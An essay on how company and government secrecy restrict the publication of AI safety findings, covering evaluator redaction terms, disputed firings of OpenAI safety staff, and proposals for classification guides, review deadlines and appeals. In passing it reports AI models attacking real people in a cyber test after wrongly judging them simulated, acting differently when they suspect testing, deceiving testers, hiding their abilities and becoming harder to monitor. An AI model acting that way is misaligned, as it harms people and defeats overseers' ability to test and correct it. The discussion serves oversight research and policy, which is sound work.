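Even in cooperative evaluations, developers keep considerable control. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the independent evaluator METR examined several companies' own use of AI. Any company could withdraw partway through or redact non-public information about itself. METR marked a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. However, it sent the companies its draft a week before publication only to notify them and did not ask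 for their approval.

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If that is right, the companies' restrictions had already denied outsiders the chance to find something important, even without a secrecy law.

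Company staff see more but may find it harder to speak. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is one person's account, but it shows that the worry predates the events of 2026.

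### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI did not publicly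 say what each person had done, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR.

The researchers gave their account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote elsewhere. The letter adds that the investigation was unprecedented, that the company was writing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them.

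Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, senior staff knew of this work and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to *The Information*, a news site that had reported concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest Astra model.

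Nobody outside the company can settle this from the public record. OpenAI may have good evidence but be unable to publish it without exposing the information it wants to protect or being unfair to the people involved. The researchers have an obvious interest in being believed, and their accounts don't rule out that some of them broke a rule. But OpenAI's statement is too general to check.

For other researchers, the uncertainty may matter more than who was right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct could suddenly lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Other employees cannot tell whether OpenAI dismissed them for serious breaches or for ordinary contact with METR. Those who talk to outside evaluators within the rules have reason to fear only in the second case, but since they don't know which happened, the cautious choice is to say less.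 According to the letter, employees were already saying less, but nobody seems to have measured it.

One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, did not come true, or at least not entirely. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research would spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models undermine attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

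NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

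### Adding government secrecy to company secrecy

How much a secrecy law would hurt a researcher depends on what they could have published without it. An academic who studies a public model through an ordinary subscription can publish almost anything, and would lose the most if Congress found a constitutional way to restrict such work. An employee or an embedded assessor already needs permission to publish, so a classification rule would replace or duplicate an existing restriction.

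Classification would still be more restrictive than company secrecy in some ways. A company can decide to publish a finding it had withheld once it has fixed a flaw, a rival has published the same result, or customers and journalists have pressed it. Apollo Research and OpenAI have together published evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test, a result a company might have preferred to keep quiet. Once an official classifies a finding, neither the company nor its partners can decide to release it, and their staff could go to prison for doing so.

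A company's secrecy is harder to challenge in other ways. Officials must be able to identify or describe the harm they expect from disclosure before they classify something, and people can request government records or appeal a classification, though the process is slow. A developer can keep a finding secret because it would hurt sales, and outsiders have no general right to request it.

The worst arrangement for alignment research would combine a confidentiality agreement with classification. If a government tester had promised the developer confidentiality and an official had also classified the logs, each could cite the other's restriction as the reason for not publishing. An outside researcher would have to overcome both restrictions, probably without seeing the contract or the classification guide.

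## Rules that would keep findings publishable

An access broker can settle most publication questions in the agreement researchers sign before they see the model. At that stage nobody knows what the research will find, so neither officials nor the developer has a particular result to protect.

### Deciding in advance what is secret

American agencies that classify information already have to write classification guides and review them at least every five years. A broker could ask the agency to agree on a guide for a single project before the work starts. The guide would list the secret elements, such as the text of the NSA's benchmark tasks, the threshold score and any unpatched software flaws. It would also list what is not secret, such as how often the model refused, whether it behaved differently when it detected signs of a test, and how the researchers determined this.

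This would limit derivative classification, which can make much of a paper secret if the classification guide is broad or vague. The NNSA set a partial precedent when it prepared nuclear risk indicators in a form it could share with Anthropic.

The main drawback is that officials who must write the list early will be tempted to make it long, because they cannot foresee what a model will do. Researchers without clearances would also need an unclassified version. Even with a good guide, an official could still classify an unlisted result that met the executive order's conditions. The agreement could at least treat unlisted findings as open unless an authorised official classified them by a fixed date.

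A broker can also keep classified material away from the researchers by running two projects on the same model. Cleared testers would use the government's tasks in a secure facility. Researchers without clearances would write their own prompts and keep their logs on ordinary computers. They would also keep the export exemption for fundamental research if nobody had the power to approve their papers.

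The British AI Security Institute's follow-up to its July 2026 security incident suggests how much an open project could learn. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated copies of the cyber test in which it had attacked real people. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. These conclusions don't depend on the details of any hacking technique, so a team could probably have reached them with an invented task.

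Separate projects require more computing power and staff time, and the developer has to trust people outside a secure facility with an unreleased model. The cleared team may also see something worrying that it cannot describe to the open team. A guide could reduce this problem by letting the cleared team pass on a general tip, such as checking how the model behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

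### A deadline and a short list of grounds

Some review before publication is probably unavoidable when a government arranges access to an unreleased model. The agreement could give the broker 30 days, the time the executive order already gives an agency to decide whether a contractor's result needs classification. The broker could ask for cuts only to protect:

- information that the guide lists as classified;
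- trade secrets that the developer supplied for the project;
- working details of a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, for a fixed period.

Reviewers would have to mark each passage they objected to and state which ground applied. They could not object that a conclusion was wrong, embarrassing or badly timed. Researchers would know in advance what they risked losing, more clearly than they did under the voluntary cryptography reviews of the 1980s.

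A deadline has little force unless the author may publish when it passes. However, a missed deadline cannot declassify anything, because only authorized officials can do that. An author who published after 30 days of silence might be safe from a claim under the agreement but could still be prosecuted. The agency would therefore need to assign the review to someone with the authority to classify and declassify, who would have to answer in writing. Hurried reviewers may also refuse whatever they do not understand. The third ground has a further drawback, because a power to delay publication could suspend the team's export exemption until the delay ended.

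### How redaction terms have worked inside companies

Two developers have recently agreed written publication terms with outside evaluators, which offer some evidence of how a list of grounds works in practice. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access to its systems. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish their reasoning.

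OpenAI's agreements followed in November. The terms for Apollo Research come from the company's announcement as Mowshowitz quotes it, and the terms for Transluce come from Transluce's own account.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company may remove** | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
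| **What evaluators may say about it** | Whether the company made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How the redactions affect the conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| **Other limits on publishing** | None announced | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

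A company can remove much of the evidence behind a finding for a reason that sounds legitimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported METR's first results under close access, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

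That is a real concern, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. Other experts might have helped choose between the interpretations if they had seen the evidence. METR did list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

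A METR review two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication, but Anthropic made no redactions. The difference is probably due to access, since the earlier team saw only an internal risk report while the later one also saw extensive company data. A broker who negotiates deeper access can therefore expect more requests for cuts, and removing a veto will not necessarily get more evidence into print.

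Removing the veto still matters when the evaluator disagrees with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with a veto could have kept that disagreement private.

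Under OpenAI's terms, which also restrict the wording of the report, Transluce will test at least one internal model but can publish only what it learns about released ones. Transluce therefore can't tell the public about a problem that appears during development and disappears before release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request, although Transluce may report which requests OpenAI declined.

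The rule about conversations at Apollo Research is sensible because an employee's casual remark may be wrong. But a true remark may also stay private if OpenAI will not confirm it and the evaluators cannot prove it. The evaluators are then allowed to say that OpenAI declined to provide confirmation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the arrangement. OpenAI also provides for disclosure periods, which can delay publication.

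A government broker could copy the right to disclose that material has been removed from a report. This right places little burden on the agency, and without it a reader may mistake a heavily cut report for a complete one.

### A public summary of every classified result

When an agency classifies a safety finding, outsiders may never learn that it exists. A broker's agreement could require a short public summary of each classified finding within, for example, 60 days. The summary would include the kind of finding, whether the model was in public use, whether the developer knew about the problem, and whether anyone had fixed it. If a model had deceived its testers, the summary would mention the deception but leave out the task the model had been working on.

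METR used a similar process for its review of several companies earlier in 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report. An agency could likewise give full results to people with clearances and a shorter version to other researchers. But someone has to write both versions, and an official with a deadline may produce a summary too vague to use.

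The British institute has shown that a government body can publish alignment results from early access to models. On 2 December 2026 it released *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report on how easily people or other AI systems can catch a model doing something undesirable. Drawing on tests run before models were released, the researchers found that many of the properties that make detection possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

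UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that one AI agent typically monitors another by reading its reasoning and checking what it does. The general finding that this monitoring is getting harder gives an attacker little specific help, but it gives anyone who relies on these monitors a reason to add other safeguards.

British law did not make publication easier. The institute belongs to a government department, so its civil servants are subject to the Official Secrets Act 1989, which also covers government contractors. The Act makes it a crime for most civil servants to make a damaging disclosure about defence or international relations without authority. It also covers information that would be likely to lead to a crime if disclosed, which could include a working jailbreak. Members of the intelligence services, and anyone a minister formally notifies, face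 a stricter rule that covers any information about security or intelligence they got through their work, even if disclosing it does no damage.

These offences carry a maximum sentence of two years in prison, and the Act contains no public interest defence. The institute's researchers can publish because their employer authorises it. A future government could stop most of this publication without changing the law, as the White House did when it told CAISI to pause its reports. The institute also depends on developers' goodwill. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on them.

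### The objection that summaries give too much away

Security agencies would probably object that even a careful summary can reveal a method or a weakness. If the NSA announced that a model had found a way into a certain kind of industrial control system, attackers would know where to look. A report that testers had caught a model hiding its abilities might reveal that they could detect this, and a developer could then train its next model to avoid detection. Several summaries that are each harmless could also reveal a secret when read together. A rule requiring a summary of every result would make this worse, because readers could learn something from a missing or late summary.

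METR's experience gives this objection some support. Some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information, and METR was dealing with commercial secrets, not flaws an enemy could use.

The best reply is that the agency can choose how general to make the summary. It can leave out the type of target, combine several results, or wait until the developer has fixed the flaw. The British report described trends across models without publishing a method of attack. If even a general sentence would be dangerous, the agency could postpone the summary, provided someone outside the agency agreed and the agency set a date to reconsider. The objection is then strongest for a small group of cyber findings and much weaker for evidence that a model lies.

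Secrecy can also harm security. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra is writing about companies, but the same problem arises if an agency announces that a secret test found little risk. Researchers cannot improve the test or notice its mistakes unless they know something about the evidence behind the result.

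That argument also shows that a summary can do little by itself. If the NSA published a paragraph reporting that a model had deceived its testers, other researchers would know what to investigate, but they would have to trust the agency's judgement until they could repeat the result. A summary is therefore most useful alongside a separate open project in which they can try to repeat it.

### Challenging a classification

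American rules already let people with authorised access challenge a classification internally. The challenge need not be detailed. They can simply ask, in good faith, why the information is classified or why it has a particular level, and the executive order forbids retaliation against them for asking.

The agency is supposed to reply to a challenge in writing within 60 days. If it cannot, it must say when it will, and after 120 days without an answer the challenger can go to the interagency appeals panel. The challenger can also go to the panel if the agency leaves an internal appeal unanswered for 90 days. These waits are long for research on a model that may be in use for less than a year, and the panel's backlog adds to them.

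Company employees and university evaluators with clearances could use this procedure, but not co-authors without clearances or outside researchers who only suspected that a result existed. Like any member of the public, those excluded could ask the agency to review a record for declassification, but they would have to describe it well enough for officials to find it. Neither procedure covers manuscripts under prepublication review, so the agreement that gives a researcher access can remove the most obvious way to contest a decision about the resulting paper.

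An access agreement could fill this gap by letting authors appeal to a small committee outside the agency. Its members would need clearances and knowledge of AI, and the agency would choose only a minority of them. They would hear the author's argument even if the author could not see the secret information, and would decide within about a month. The existing panel is less independent because its members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the national security adviser.

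A private agreement could not give such a committee the power to declassify information. The president could grant that power by executive order, but otherwise the committee's decisions would only be advice. Few people are suited to serve on it, and many of them have worked for the companies or agencies whose decisions they would review.

Even advice could have some effect if the committee published it. METR (2026) had the full text when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and it assessed how much the company had redacted and whether the company's public reasons were justified. METR could not restore a redacted passage, but its judgement gave readers a reason to trust or doubt the cuts. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, disputes over redactions can go to the company's executives and then to the board's safety committee. That committee is independent of management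 but still part of OpenAI, so an appeal to it is more like an agency's internal appeal than an outside one.

### Sorting findings by how dangerous they are

Some proposals focus on getting findings to the right officials. In 2024 Pistillo and Stix suggested breaking a dangerous capability into the milder abilities that come before it, and placing each in a zone according to how close it is to an agreed red line. A developer would report an ability to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests revealed it. The institute would protect information more strictly in zones nearer the red line, marking it as controlled or classifying it if necessary. It could share the information with foreign institutes that had adequate security.

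Early reports would give officials time to respond. Pistillo and Stix found that none of the voluntary frameworks they reviewed required companies to share such information before release. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the model's safety document in August. The zones would at least keep officials from treating every mild ability as highly secret.

Pistillo and Stix deliberately did not address what the public should learn. Their scheme would need a rule for releasing information from the less dangerous zones, and another for moving information to a lower zone once other models had the same ability. Without these rules, an institute could collect many early warnings that independent researchers never saw. The scheme also fits capabilities much better than misbehaviour, because a model's tendency to deceive its testers is not obviously a step towards one particular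 red line.

### Outside assessors with clearances

In an October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors of the government's standards for testing covered frontier models. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government and already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

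Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Liu acknowledges that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have most of what they need.

The centres could catch problems the NSA had missed, such as an impossible task or a model that cheated. But they would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. An assessor that often embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing future contracts.

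Clearances would let the assessors see the evidence but not publish it. The assessors would also know whether the benchmark was sound, but a university researcher would know no more than before. Liu also recommends that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would help the researcher more directly, because a laboratory could find out whether it qualified for early access and criticise the criteria if they left out safety research.

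The assessors' contracts could also require them to write an unclassified version of each assessment for publication. They would be well placed to do this because they would know which details were secret and would have less reason than the NSA to hide a mistake in its test.
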